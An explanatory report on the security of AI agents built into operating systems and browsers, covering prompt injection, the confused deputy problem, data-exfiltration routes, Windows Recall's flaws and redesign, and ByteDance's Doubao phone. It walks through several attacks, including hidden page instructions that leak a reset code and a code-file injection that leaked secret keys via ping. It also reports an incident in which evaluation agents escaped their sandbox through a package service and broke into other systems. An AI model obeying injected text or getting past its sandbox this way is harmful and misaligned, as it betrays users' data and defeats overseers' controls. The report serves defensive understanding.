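# AI agents built into operating systems and browsers: security risks and defences

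## How operating systems and browsers keep programs and websites apart, and what an AI agent changes

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as answer questions. Software companies are building these agents into operating systems, web browsers and office suites, where they can read the screen, open files and use the accounts the user has logged into. Some are computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, or their software equivalents. Others are built into agentic browsers, where they can read web pages and, in many products, act on them. ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Google's Gemini in Chrome are examples of agentic browsers.

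Computers and browsers contain many barriers that stop one program, or one website, from reading or changing what belongs to another. Engineers designed these barriers for programs that follow fixed code. But an agent chooses its actions based on text it reads, some of it written by strangers, and it often has access to both sides of a barrier at once. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes agents as challenging security assumptions that have held for decades.

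### User accounts, processes and sandboxes

An operating system decides what a program may do largely by the account it runs under. When Alice signs in to Windows, the system creates an access token that records her identity and privileges, meaning what she may read, change or run. The desktop runs with this token, and Microsoft's *How User Account Control works* explains that programs she starts from it inherit the token. Her text editor, games and mail program therefore all run as Alice and cannot open another person's private files on the same machine. Changing the system itself requires higher rights. Even an administrator's programs start with ordinary ones, and Windows asks for consent before granting more, by default on a separate screen that only Windows processes can reach.

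All this does little to separate two programs that the same person runs. An ordinary desktop program, which Microsoft calls a "full trust" app, can reach most system resources directly. Restricting it requires a sandbox, which is an enforced limit on what a program can reach. Windows has one called AppContainer. A program inside it can open only part of the file system, and under Microsoft's *Win32 app isolation*, the developer must declare in advance any further access the program needs.

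Phones went further and sandboxed apps by default. Android gives each app its own user ID, as if each app were a different person, and runs it in its own process. The kernel, the core of the operating system, then stops one app from reading another's data. According to Android's *Application Sandbox*, an app on a properly configured phone generally has to compromise the kernel's security to escape its sandbox.

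### The bank tab and the attacker's tab

A browser has to solve the same problem inside a single program. Suppose Alice has her bank account open in one tab and an attacker's page in the next. Both pages run code on her computer under the same user account. The browser's own sandbox keeps both pages' code away from her files, and the same-origin policy keeps the attacker's code out of the bank's page.

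Browsers identify a website by its origin, which is the combination of scheme (such as https), host name and port. Two pages on the same host have different origins if one loads over http and the other over https. The same-origin policy stops pages from one origin from reading or changing pages from another. The policy is meant to let people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with their sessions on honest ones, according to *Same Origin Policy* by W3C, the web's main standards body.

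A session usually depends on a cookie. After Alice logs in, the bank's server gives her browser a small piece of text containing a session identifier, and the browser attaches it to later requests to the bank. The server treats any request that carries the cookie as hers. Browsers traditionally attached cookies whichever site caused the request. W3C's working draft *Standardizing Security Semantics of Cross-Site Cookies* calls this "ambient authority". An attacker's page could therefore make Alice's browser submit a form to her bank with the cookie attached, an attack known as cross-site request forgery. Websites can now restrict this with a cookie setting named SameSite. Browsers built on Chromium apply an intermediate version of it by default, according to *Third-party cookies* in MDN, Mozilla's developer documentation.

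The policy also governs iframes, which embed one web page inside another and often carry advertisements, maps or video players from a different origin. web.dev's *Same-origin policy* states that a page may generally embed material from another origin but may not read it. If the bank allows other sites to frame its pages, the attacker can display one in an iframe, but the attacker's code cannot read the balance in it. Similarly, an advertisement in an iframe from another origin cannot read the mail on the webmail page around it.

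The same-origin policy restricts receiving information from other origins far more than sending information to them. A page may link to any site and load an image from almost any server, and the request for that image can carry data in its address. W3C points out that a web that forbade sending across origins would have no links between sites. Because sending is mostly allowed, the policy does little to stop exfiltration, the transfer of private data to an attacker, once a component has obtained a secret.

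### How an agent sees and acts

The software around the model collects the model's input. It may send the visible text of a page, or the page's underlying structure, which can include text that never appears on the screen. It may send the accessibility tree, a simplified list of buttons, fields and labels that programs supply to screen readers for blind people. Or it may take a screenshot, which captures everything the screen displays, from any app or origin.

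The model then outputs an action, which can be a click at some position, text to type, or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request, such as searching the mailbox or opening a file, that ordinary software carries out. Many products connect agents to their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The result goes back into the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. A web page or email that the agent opens therefore ends up in the same input as the user's request.

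In most designs the agent also has the user's own access. An agent that runs as an ordinary desktop program inherits the user's token, and an agent in the browser uses the user's cookies. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven agentic browsers for *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026) and found that all of them worked with pages as the logged-in user sees them.

The browser still stops the attacker's code in one of Alice's tabs from reading the bank's page in the other, but an agent that can read and type in both tabs can carry information between them. If text on the attacker's page can steer the agent, the attacker can use the agent to read the bank's page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that the same-origin policy in such a browser is only as strong as the agent's resistance to manipulation. A phone assistant that reads the whole screen creates the same problem for app sandboxes,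 because it can see what the bank app displays even though the kernel still protects the app's files.

### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types it into the model's input. In September 2022 Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, was told to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an order to output something else, which the model followed even when the prompt warned that the passage might contain tricks. The developer Simon Willison named the flaw a day later in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). The company Preamble had already reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May of that year, according to its paper *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022).

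In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that the model will read while working for someone else, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. Microsoft calls this cross-prompt injection, or XPIA. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant. Bing Chat also ran in a sidebar of the Edge browser, where it could read the open page, and the researchers found that instructions on the page could influence it while being invisible to the user. They compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code. They also foresaw worms, in which an assistant reads a malicious email and then sends copies of it to others.

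People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which someone persuades a model to break its maker's rules. The victim of indirect prompt injection is the user, but Willison (2025) complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that developers who confuse the two ignore the problem because they think it only means a chatbot might embarrass its vendor, which doesn't concern them.

### One stream of text

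A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. The sequence includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the web page and the results of earlier tool calls. Developers label each part by role (system, user or tool) and train models not to follow instructions in text from tools. The labels influence the model's output, but so does everything else in the sequence.

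Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how weak the labels are. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained simple classifiers to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Because only the labels varied, the classifiers could learn only the labels' effect. Yet when the researchers put text that sounded like a user inside a tool label, the classifiers mostly identified it as user text, because sounding like the user produced much the same internal signal as carrying the user's label. The measure also predicted the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wants. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, that rate rose from 2% where the confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

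Better training might narrow that gap, but *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in one shared numerical space with no enforced separation between them. The proof does not rule out other designs. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists several under study, including blocks of input that a model could read but not execute. It describes today's delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering, but not as a hard security boundary.

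### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a website weakness that engineers have known about for nearly thirty years. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a website inserts a visitor's input directly into an SQL command, a visitor who enters a fragment of SQL instead of a name can make the database execute it. Parameterised queries prevent this by giving the database a fixed command with a placeholder and supplying the input separately, so that the database treats the input as a value whatever it contains. In 2022 Willison hoped prompts could be built the same way, but by April 2023 he thought this would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture of language models.

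The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has since warned against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, accepts that the two look alike. His example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where one candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve the application. Programmers can enforce the distinction between commands and values in a database because it handles them separately, but a language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far, so it has no such distinction to enforce. Engineers who think in terms of SQL will expect a complete fix and may believe a vendor who offers one. David C advises them to assume that some risk will remain, to limit the damage an attack can do, and to avoid using language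 models for jobs that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) does group the two together, because in both a single channel carries control and data. But it reaches nearly the same practical conclusion, that developers have to enforce the separation outside the model. The disagreement is mostly about what the analogy leads engineers to expect.

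Agents would still be vulnerable even if a model could separate instructions from data perfectly, because they often need to follow instructions they find. Someone who asks an agent to use an unfamiliar service wants it to read the documentation and do what the documentation says. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, makes this point and adds that hostile data can do harm without containing any command. For example, a false account number on an invoice could lead an agent to send money to the wrong account.

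### The confused deputy

David C prefers an older comparison, the confused deputy: a trusted program tricked into using its own privileges for someone who lacks them. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (1988), in which Hardy tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates source code into runnable form, had permission from the operating system to write to a system directory, where it collected usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and Tymshare lost its billing records.

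Hardy concluded that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and its user's, and could not specify which one to use for a given write. The code itself contained no errors. He proposed using capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and grant permission to use it. To make the compiler write to the billing file, the user would have had to supply a capability for it, which the user did not have.

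An agent is in the compiler's position because it holds Alice's authority and takes in requests both from her and from whoever wrote the page she is reading. Cross-site request forgery is the same mistake, with the browser and its cookies as the deputy. Hardy's remedy only partly applies to agents. A programmer could state which authority the compiler should use for each file, but a model that has read the page along with the request cannot reliably tell which one led to its next action. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". He recommends a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes content from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A model reading email from strangers would then have no access to tools that a stranger should not control.

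### Three conditions for data theft

Willison identifies three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: the agent has access to private data, it reads untrusted content, and it can send data out. He calls them the lethal trifecta.

Suppose Alice uses an assistant that can search her mailbox, and she asks it to summarise a blog post she has opened. The post contains hidden instructions to look up her latest password-reset code and to include in the summary an image from the attacker's server whose address contains the code. If the assistant complies, Alice's browser requests the image in order to display it, and that request sends the code to the attacker. Alice doesn't click on anything, and she sees a summary, perhaps with a broken image in it.

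One option is to remove the private data by running the assistant without access to the mailbox or any logged-in account. The hidden text may still steer the model, and the summary may be false, but the model has no code to put in the address. Alice could instead remove the untrusted content by using the assistant only on documents she wrote herself, so the attacker's text never reaches it. This rule is hard to follow in a browser, and giving the assistant access to her mailbox also breaks it, since anyone can send her an email. The last option is to block every channel that could send the data out. If the software displays no images from unknown servers and offers no other channel, the code stays on Alice's screen even if the model fetches it and prints it in the summary.

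Willison lists more than a dozen products with flaws of this kind and reports that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the particular route through which data could leave. But data can also leave through a link that the user might click or any tool that can make a web request, and people who connect their own selection of tools through MCP can recreate the three conditions without noticing. These conditions also cover only data theft, whereas an agent that can delete files or transfer money can do damage without sending any data out.

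### Probabilistic and deterministic defences

Probabilistic defences lower the chance that an attack succeeds. Vendors mark untrusted passages as data, run detectors that look for injected text, and train models to disregard instructions in web pages. These defences are weak against an attacker who can keep trying. Willison calls a product that catches 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security. If attempts were independent, twenty of them would give the attacker a 64% chance of at least one success against such a product (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attackers can do better, because they learn from each failure. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which human testers routinely reached 100% success against models with near-perfect scores on safety benchmarks.

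A deterministic defence is one that ordinary code enforces, whatever the model outputs. For example, the Android kernel blocks an app from opening another app's files, and a network filter can allow an agent to contact only three named servers. Roesner and Kohlbrenner similarly distinguish what an agent *cannot* do, because the browser never gives it the means, from what it *will not* do, because its training discourages it. An observer may be unable to tell these apart until a more effective prompt injection gets the agent to do something its training discouraged.

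*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that developers treat the model the way an operating system treats an unknown program, as an untrusted component. A checker would apply an explicit policy to every request the model makes. A second language model would not qualify as the checker, because an attacker can target it too.

Deterministic defences can still fail, and the hard part is writing the policy. An app's developer can list the permissions it needs because its purpose is fairly fixed, but an agent's purpose changes with every request. For example, "send the report to the new client" may legitimately involve an address the system has never seen. Tightening the policy blocks more attacks but also more useful work. One response is information-flow control, which labels data by source and secrecy and uses those labels to decide which flows to block. Another is to ask the user to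 approve each doubtful step, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research showing that people do not reliably notice warnings and pay less attention when prompts are frequent.

### Fooling the model and breaking the software

Some attacks on an agent exploit bugs in its ordinary software, such as permission checks, browser extensions, stored files and network services, rather than the way the model reads text. A developer can permanently fix a missing permission check. After a prompt injection, the developer can usually block the route the attack took, but the model remains vulnerable to other injected text.

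Many real attacks need both a model that can be fooled and an ordinary mistake in the security rules around it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked for human approval before running many of the commands that could send data to unknown servers, but its developers had made the mistake of exempting ping, a utility that tests whether another machine responds. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an attack in which an instruction hidden in a code file made the model read secret keys and put them in the name of the machine to ping. Looking up that name sent the keys to a server the attacker controlled.

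The software can also fail with no attacker present. In the 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations, running with some model-level safeguards switched off, had no direct route to the internet. But they could use a shared service for downloading software packages, which could make outside requests on their behalf. This made the service a deputy in Hardy's sense, with more authority than the programs it served. The agents used it to reach the internet, broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

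## Windows Recall, a searchable record of the screen

Recall is a feature of Windows 11 that takes a screenshot every few seconds and lets the user search them in ordinary language. Microsoft announced it in May 2024 for Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip that can run AI models on the machine. Recall takes no actions for the user, so it is not an AI agent, but like many agents it needs access to what other apps display. It also keeps a record of that content. Its history shows how hard it is for Windows to protect such a record from other programs on the same computer.

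### What Recall stores

Suppose Alice remembers that a friend recommended a Korean restaurant, but not its name or which app they were using. She can describe the recommendation to Recall, which finds the screenshot of the conversation. Recall processes each screenshot in advance. It extracts the text with optical character recognition and converts text and images into vectors, which are lists of numbers that let it match items by meaning as well as exact words. All of this happens on Alice's computer.

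Recall also stores information about her activity. Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) says this includes the time of each snapshot, the text in the window's title bar, how long she spent in the app, and any link the app supplied for reopening the content. Udbhav Tiwari and Meredith Whittaker of the messaging app Signal described the database in *AI Agent, AI Spy*, a December 2025 talk. In the transcript, published as Learning Library's *Velvet Glove Coup*, Tiwari says that one table holds the text from the captured windows, including messages that reached the computer encrypted. Another table was empty, but he thought Microsoft had designed it to sort activity into topics such as medical, financial and travel.

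### What a thief gains

Infostealers are malware that automatically collects saved usernames and passwords, which criminals resell in bulk. An infostealer running under Alice's account could already take its own screenshots, but only after it was installed. Recall gives it a record of her screen from the months before, and Willison (2024) pointed out in *1st June 2024* that malware could now find that record in a single file.

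Windows Recall keeps some history that would otherwise be gone. threedots.ovh's *Recall* (2024) compares the feature with a browser's cache, which expires and may not cover every page. Windows Recall collects far more consistently and may still have a copy of something the user has deleted elsewhere.

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher and former Microsoft employee, tested an early version of Recall for *Stealing everything you've ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*. He found that the database kept deleted emails and chat messages, as well as messages that senders had set to disappear. The record of several days' work took up only about 90 kilobytes, so a thief could copy months of records in seconds. When he ran an off-the-shelf infostealer, Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint detected it but took more than ten minutes to respond, and by then the data had left the computer.

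The record can also contain other people's private information. If an insurance clerk looks up customers on a PC with Recall, the PC keeps a copy of what the clerk saw. Beaumont warned that criminals could assemble customer data from such copies without accessing the insurer's own systems.

### The readable database of 2024

The early version of Recall did little to keep malware from reading its data. It wrote the extracted text to an ordinary database file in the user's own folder, where any program running as that user could open it. Disk encryption protected the data from someone who stole the laptop but not from a program running on it, because Windows decrypts files for whoever has logged in. Beaumont also said he could read the database from a different user account on the same machine. Recall was on by default, so people who didn't want it had to turn it off during setup.

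Alexander Hagenah, a cybersecurity strategist, then released TotalRecall, a demonstration tool that extracted and displayed everything in the unencrypted database. "It's all plain text," he said in Wired's *This Hacker Tool Extracts All the Data Collected by Windows' New Recall*. He said he wanted to encourage Microsoft to make changes before the launch, due on 18 June 2024.

Microsoft first promised to turn Recall off by default, encrypt the search index and require users to prove they were present before searching. On 13 June 2024, it then withdrew Recall from the general launch and moved it to the Windows Insider Program, whose members test unfinished versions of Windows (Microsoft, *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs*, 2024). Microsoft released a redesigned version to Insiders that autumn and more widely in April 2025.

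### The redesign

Recall is now opt-in. Each user has to turn it on for their own account, and a company's administrators can allow Recall but cannot turn it on for their staff. Users can also remove it from Windows.

If Alice does turn Recall on, it encrypts each snapshot with a separate key and also encrypts the search index. The computer's security chip, the Trusted Platform Module, protects the keys and ties them to Alice's identity in Windows Hello, the Windows sign-in system that uses a face, fingerprint or PIN. Only code inside a virtualization-based security (VBS) enclave can use the keys.

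A VBS enclave is an area of memory isolated by the hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system that controls which parts of memory other software can reach. An ordinary program loads the enclave's code, but once that code is running, the program, the Windows kernel and the computer's administrators cannot read or change it. Taking over the operating system should therefore not be enough to obtain the keys.

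When Alice opens Recall, Windows Hello checks that she is there and authorises the enclave to answer her searches. The enclave briefly decrypts data, runs the search and returns the results to a background program called the Snapshot Service. Windows runs this service as a protected process, as it does antivirus software, which restricts other programs' access to its memory. The results then go to the part of Recall that displays them. This part is outside the enclave, and Microsoft calls it "untrusted". Alice's authorisation expires after a while, and Recall limits how quickly anyone can send it queries.

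Microsoft claimed that this design "restricts attempts by latent malware trying to 'ride along' with a user authentication". Such malware would wait on a computer until the user signed in to Recall, then use that authorisation to steal the data. Microsoft's attack specialists spent months reviewing and testing the design, and the company hired an outside firm to do the same.

The redesign fixed the problem of the readable file. A journalist for Tom's Hardware found the database in its old location but could not open it or the screenshots (*Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers*). Tiwari considers the changes insufficient but accepts that a thief with a closed, encrypted laptop would find it almost impossible to reach the data.

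A PIN is still enough to open Recall. Setup requires a face or fingerprint, and Microsoft describes the PIN as a fallback in case the sensor breaks, but the journalist viewed the whole timeline with a four-digit PIN. The PIN also worked from another computer through TeamViewer, a remote-access program. Someone who knows Alice's PIN, such as a partner, may therefore be able to read her Recall history without malware.

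### How well the filter works

Besides encrypting the snapshots it saves, Recall filters out some content before saving. It leaves out private browsing windows in supported browsers, as well as films and other content protected by digital rights management (DRM), which prevents copying. Users can also exclude particular apps and websites. Another filter, on by default, uses a classifier to look for passwords, payment cards and national identity numbers. If it finds any, Recall does not save the snapshot.

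Recall filters a website only when it is in the front tab. Microsoft's *Filtering apps, websites, and sensitive information in Recall* warns that Recall can still record parts of an excluded site that are embedded in another page, and the site's name when it appears in the list of open tabs or the browser's history.

The sensitive-information filter is less predictable, because it has to recognise secrets by their appearance. Tom's Hardware tested the version released to Insiders in late 2024. Recall did not save card details on the payment pages of two real shops, but it did capture a card number in Notepad with "Capital One Visa" written beside it, a loan application containing a Social Security number, and a home-made web form that asked for a credit card number.

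The Register's *Tested* (2025) reported better results the following year. The filter blocked Chrome's password manager, a bank page with account numbers, and a home-made payment form. But when the tester removed phrases such as "Enter payment info" from the form, Recall captured the card number, expiry date and security code. It blocked a list of passwords that included the words "username" and "password" but captured a list without them. It also blocked a passport photo, but captured the photo when another window partly covered it.

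Both tests used examples that the filter might misclassify, so they are weak evidence of how often it fails in normal use. They do suggest that the filter depends heavily on nearby words, and people often write down passwords without labelling them. The filter also covers only certain kinds of data. The Register's tester found his bank balance and recent deposits in the snapshots, and a page about an illness might contain nothing that the filter looks for.

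### TotalRecall Reloaded

Hagenah examined Recall again in 2026. He described the enclave as "rock solid" and studied what happens to the data after the enclave decrypts it, rather than trying to break the encryption.

To show Alice her timeline, Recall passes the decrypted data to a Windows process called AIXHost.exe. Neowin's *Windows 11's controversial Recall is under fire again, while Microsoft denies flaws* reports that this process lacks protections that Windows gives some other sensitive programs: it isn't a protected process, it has no AppContainer sandbox, and Windows doesn't check that only approved code runs inside it. Malware running as Alice can load its own code into AIXHost.exe and use it to request data from Recall. Because Recall trusts any code inside the process, AIXHost.exe becomes a confused deputy, using access meant for Alice on behalf of the malware.

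Hagenah demonstrated this with a tool called TotalRecall Reloaded, which needs neither administrator rights nor a kernel flaw. It waits until Alice opens Recall and signs in with Windows Hello, then extracts the screenshots, text and activity data. According to Windows Central's *The vault is solid, the delivery truck is not*, the tool can keep its access long after she stops using Recall.

Without waiting for her, the tool could retrieve the most recent screenshot, read some information about the database and delete everything Recall had stored. Deletion could destroy evidence that investigators might need after an attack, though it wouldn't reveal anything to a thief.

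Reaching the full history is still harder than it was in 2024, when newly arrived malware could copy the file immediately. If Alice turned Recall on but never opened it, the tool would have no sign-in to exploit and could take only the latest screenshot and some metadata. But people turn Recall on to search it, and malware can wait until they sign in.

### Whether it counts as a vulnerability

Hagenah sent Microsoft his source code and instructions on 6 March 2026. Microsoft opened a case nine days later and closed it on 3 April, concluding that the tool "operates within the current, documented security design of Recall", according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*. Hagenah released the tool later that month. Beaumont confirmed the problem, and daily.dev's *Microsoft's Windows Recall still allows silent data extraction* reports that he saw no antivirus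 alert.

Microsoft says the tool bypasses no security boundary. The boundary that matters in Windows is between user accounts, and malware running as Alice already has her privileges, so it could open many of her documents or record her screen. Recall must also decrypt data somewhere to show it to her. If Microsoft treated every such attack as a vulnerability, it would have to treat much of the way the Windows desktop normally works as a vulnerability too. Microsoft's newer design for AI agents gives them separate accounts, partly because Windows enforces the boundary between accounts.

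Hagenah complains that Microsoft promised more protection than Recall provides. Microsoft said the redesign would restrict malware that uses a person's own sign-in to gain access, which is how his tool works. Microsoft had written "restricts" rather than "prevents", and it replied that the time limit on authorisation and the limits on queries reduce the damage. Yet those limits didn't stop the tool from extracting the full history, which is what made Recall an attractive target.

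The screenshot that the tool retrieved without Windows Hello is harder for Microsoft to explain. Microsoft says that in the redesign, snapshots are available only after the user authenticates. The argument that programs share Alice's privileges does not explain why this one was available before then.

Microsoft is right about the boundary, but that does not make the protection adequate. The company built an enclave that keeps out even the kernel, so it could reasonably have protected the process that receives the decrypted data too. A program running as Alice might still take screenshots of the results on her screen, but this protection could limit the theft to results she had looked at.

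### A flaw in another enclave

TotalRecall Reloaded bypassed the enclave, but in October 2026 the security firm Doyensec described how it had run its own code inside a different one. That enclave belongs to a Windows feature that warns people when they type their Windows password somewhere unsafe, according to The Hacker News' *Four-Byte Write and Timing Bug Let Researchers Run Code in Windows SmartScreen* (2026). It holds a hash of the password, a scrambled version that Windows can use for comparison.

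Doyensec found that the enclave failed to check a memory address properly under certain conditions. The researchers combined this flaw with a timing error to control what the enclave ran. The attack required code already running on the computer, and the researchers did not show that they could steal a password. Microsoft fixed the flaw on 8 September 2026 and said it knew of no real attacks.

The flaw was in that enclave's own code, not in the hypervisor that isolates all enclaves, so it does not give anyone a way into Recall. But it shows that isolation can fail if an enclave's code mishandles outside input, and Recall's enclave also has to accept requests from ordinary Windows software. Microsoft's update stops Windows from loading the vulnerable version of the password enclave. Windows has no general blocklist for vulnerable enclaves, however, so a future flaw would need its own measures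 to stop attackers from using an outdated copy.

For now, malware has little reason to attack Recall's enclave when it can wait for AIXHost.exe to receive the data.

### Apps that hide from Recall

Signal encrypts messages end to end, so only the sender's and recipient's devices can read them. But once a message appears on screen, Recall can capture it. In May 2025 Signal began blocking this by default on Windows 11. *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025) explains that the app marks its window as DRM-protected, as a video service might, so screenshots show a blank area instead of the messages.

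This prevents Recall from saving a message at all, which protects the message better than encrypting a saved copy. But Windows applies the same block to every screenshot tool. Alice can't share the Signal window in a video call, and screen readers and magnifiers for people with impaired vision may stop working properly. She can turn the block off after confirming a warning. The block only covers her own computer, so the person she is writing to may still have a copy of the conversation in Recall.

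jlund complained that Microsoft had given developers no more precise way to keep an app out of Recall, although it already excluded private browsing windows. The makers of the Brave browser took advantage of that exception and announced in July 2025 that Brave would present every tab to Windows as private. Peter Snyder, a privacy researcher at the company, was concerned about victims of domestic violence, whose abusers might look through the snapshots for visits to support services. Brave can hide such visits from its own history, but that is little use if Windows has kept a picture of them. AdGuard, which makes software for blocking advertisements and trackers, also introduced a feature that stops Recall from taking snapshots.

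All these protections depend on Windows continuing to act on the signals that apps send it. Tiwari compared Signal's solution to putting a bandage on a bullet wound, because a Windows update or malware could change how the operating system behaves.

### Signal's case against agents in the operating system

Whittaker, Signal's president, and Tiwari, its vice president of strategy and global affairs, consider Recall an early example of a larger problem. Developers have long relied on the operating system to provide tools and leave their apps' data alone. An agent built into the system becomes more useful as it sees more emails, chats and files, so its maker has a reason to collect as much as possible. End-to-end encryption cannot prevent this collection, because messages are decrypted on the device where the agent runs. Whittaker and her colleagues say such agents break the "blood-brain barrier"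 between apps and the operating system.

They also doubt that users can meaningfully consent. An agent that asks permission for every step saves Alice little work, but if it asks only once, she cannot know in advance which accounts it will use or what it will do with them.

In their talk, Tiwari and Whittaker called for three emergency measures, which they likened to tourniquets:

- Companies should stop what they call reckless deployment, such as storing sensitive records where malware can read them.
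- Agents should have no access to an app unless its developer has explicitly allowed it in a signed file that comes with the app.
- Companies should document what their systems collect, and users should have a readable, real-time log of what an agent reads, captures and sends.

The abstract for the 39C3 talk *AI Agent, AI Spy* adds that users should be able to grant or refuse AI access for each app, and calls for protecting researchers who look for flaws. Signal has also warned that it will stop supporting a platform if it can no longer protect messages there.

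Microsoft's published answers point out that Recall stays off until Alice turns it on and that she can exclude Signal herself. Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience* also states that the company cannot view her snapshots. Signal replies that processing data locally does not make it secure, since a model on Alice's own computer could still profile her from her files. If Alice turns Recall on, it can also save what her friends write to her, although they had no part in that choice.

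The disagreement is over whether developers or users should decide what an assistant can access. Requiring developers' permission would protect even those Signal users who had never heard of Recall. But it would also let an app's maker refuse an assistant that the user wants, as the makers of several apps have done on the Doubao phone, a Chinese handset with a built-in assistant. Signal's block can also harm people who depend on screen readers. Separate permissions for accessibility tools and AI agents would avoid much of this harm, but the DRM setting that Signal uses cannot distinguish between them.

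Whittaker does not claim that the three measures would solve the underlying problem. An agent restricted to email, for example, could do less damage, but it would no longer be the general assistant that companies advertise. She gives Microsoft partial credit for fixing the worst problems with Recall, and the abstract attributes the redesign to public outrage backed by technical evidence.

### Recall and Context Vault in 2026

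Microsoft put Recall under review early in 2026, as it pulled back more broadly from adding AI features to Windows 11. That summer, it still described Recall as a preview, more than a year after the feature's wider release. Businesses can now apply their data-loss-prevention rules to snapshots, though employees must still opt in themselves. Signal still blocks Recall by default.

In October 2026, TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* reported that Microsoft was testing an app called Context Vault, developed under the name Project Pantheon. It offers AI-powered search similar to Recall's, but people have to install it from the Microsoft Store and add content by hand. It takes no automatic screenshots, so Alice's Signal messages would not be in it unless she added them. She would also have to anticipate what she might later want to find, so the restaurant her friend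 mentioned in passing would probably be missing.

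## The Doubao phone, an assistant with system privileges over other apps

In December 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, launched a phone assistant that could read the screen and tap on it in other companies' apps. Recall, by contrast, only copies what other apps display. The Doubao assistant, which shares its name with ByteDance's language model, came preinstalled on the Nubia M153, a phone from the Chinese manufacturer ZTE. Within days, buyers were having trouble with WeChat, Alipay, Taobao and several banking apps.

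### How one app can read or operate another

Android's sandbox keeps apps out of each other's files, but some apps have good reasons to work with the whole screen, so Android allows a few exceptions.

An app that records or shares the screen must first ask the user, and it receives only pictures and cannot press anything. Other apps can mark a window as secure so that it appears blank in the recording, much as Signal does on Windows.

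Accessibility services, which help people who have difficulty seeing or touching a screen, can read the text and buttons in other apps and press those buttons. The user has to switch on each service in the phone's settings. Criminals often trick people into doing this for malware that steals from bank accounts.

Android has a permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which lets a program send taps, swipes and key presses to any app as if the user had made them. Android reserves it for the phone maker's system software, and a downloaded app cannot get it even if the user agrees. Apple gives downloaded iPhone apps no way to tap inside other apps.

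Doubao had this permission on the Nubia M153, according to technical experts cited in Yicai Global's *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*. They said the permission also let the assistant read the screen. In standard Android it covers only input, so Doubao probably had a separate system privilege for reading the screen.

ByteDance could not have got such access by publishing an app, so it needed a phone maker's cooperation. The largest Chinese manufacturers have their own AI models and would accept Doubao only as a component, according to Huxiu's *豆包正在制造它的“魂器”，中兴是第一个* (2026). ZTE, whose Nubia brand sold too few phones for market analysts to list it separately, agreed to the deeper integration.

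### What Doubao did and who blocked it

A user told Doubao what they wanted, and it worked through the necessary apps one screen at a time. ByteDance's demonstration video showed it comparing prices in several shopping apps and booking restaurants. Caixin's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025) lists the shopping apps Taobao, JD.com and Pinduoduo and the travel service Trip.com among the apps it could operate. None of these companies had to do anything to make their apps work with it.

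The first batch of about 30,000 phones, priced at 3,499 yuan (about $495), sold out. WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, then logged some users out. Taobao and Alipay, the shopping and payment apps owned by Tencent's rival Alibaba, also restricted the phone. Pandaily's *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch* (2025) reported blocked logins in Alibaba's second-hand marketplace and ticketing app too.

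WeChat said it had taken no specific action against the phone and that users might have triggered its existing security controls, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*. This is plausible because apps that handle money look for automated tapping as a sign of fraud. Yeoh Chai Yeow, a cybersecurity specialist quoted in Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025), also attributes the warnings to Doubao's imitation of human touches. But Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, publicly questioned the safety of sending people's screens to the cloud, so Tencent did object to the design itself.

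Sacks (2026), in *China's Agentic AI Controversy*, reports that the banks could not tell the agent's actions from the customer's. If a customer disputes a transfer, the record of taps no longer shows whether the customer made it.

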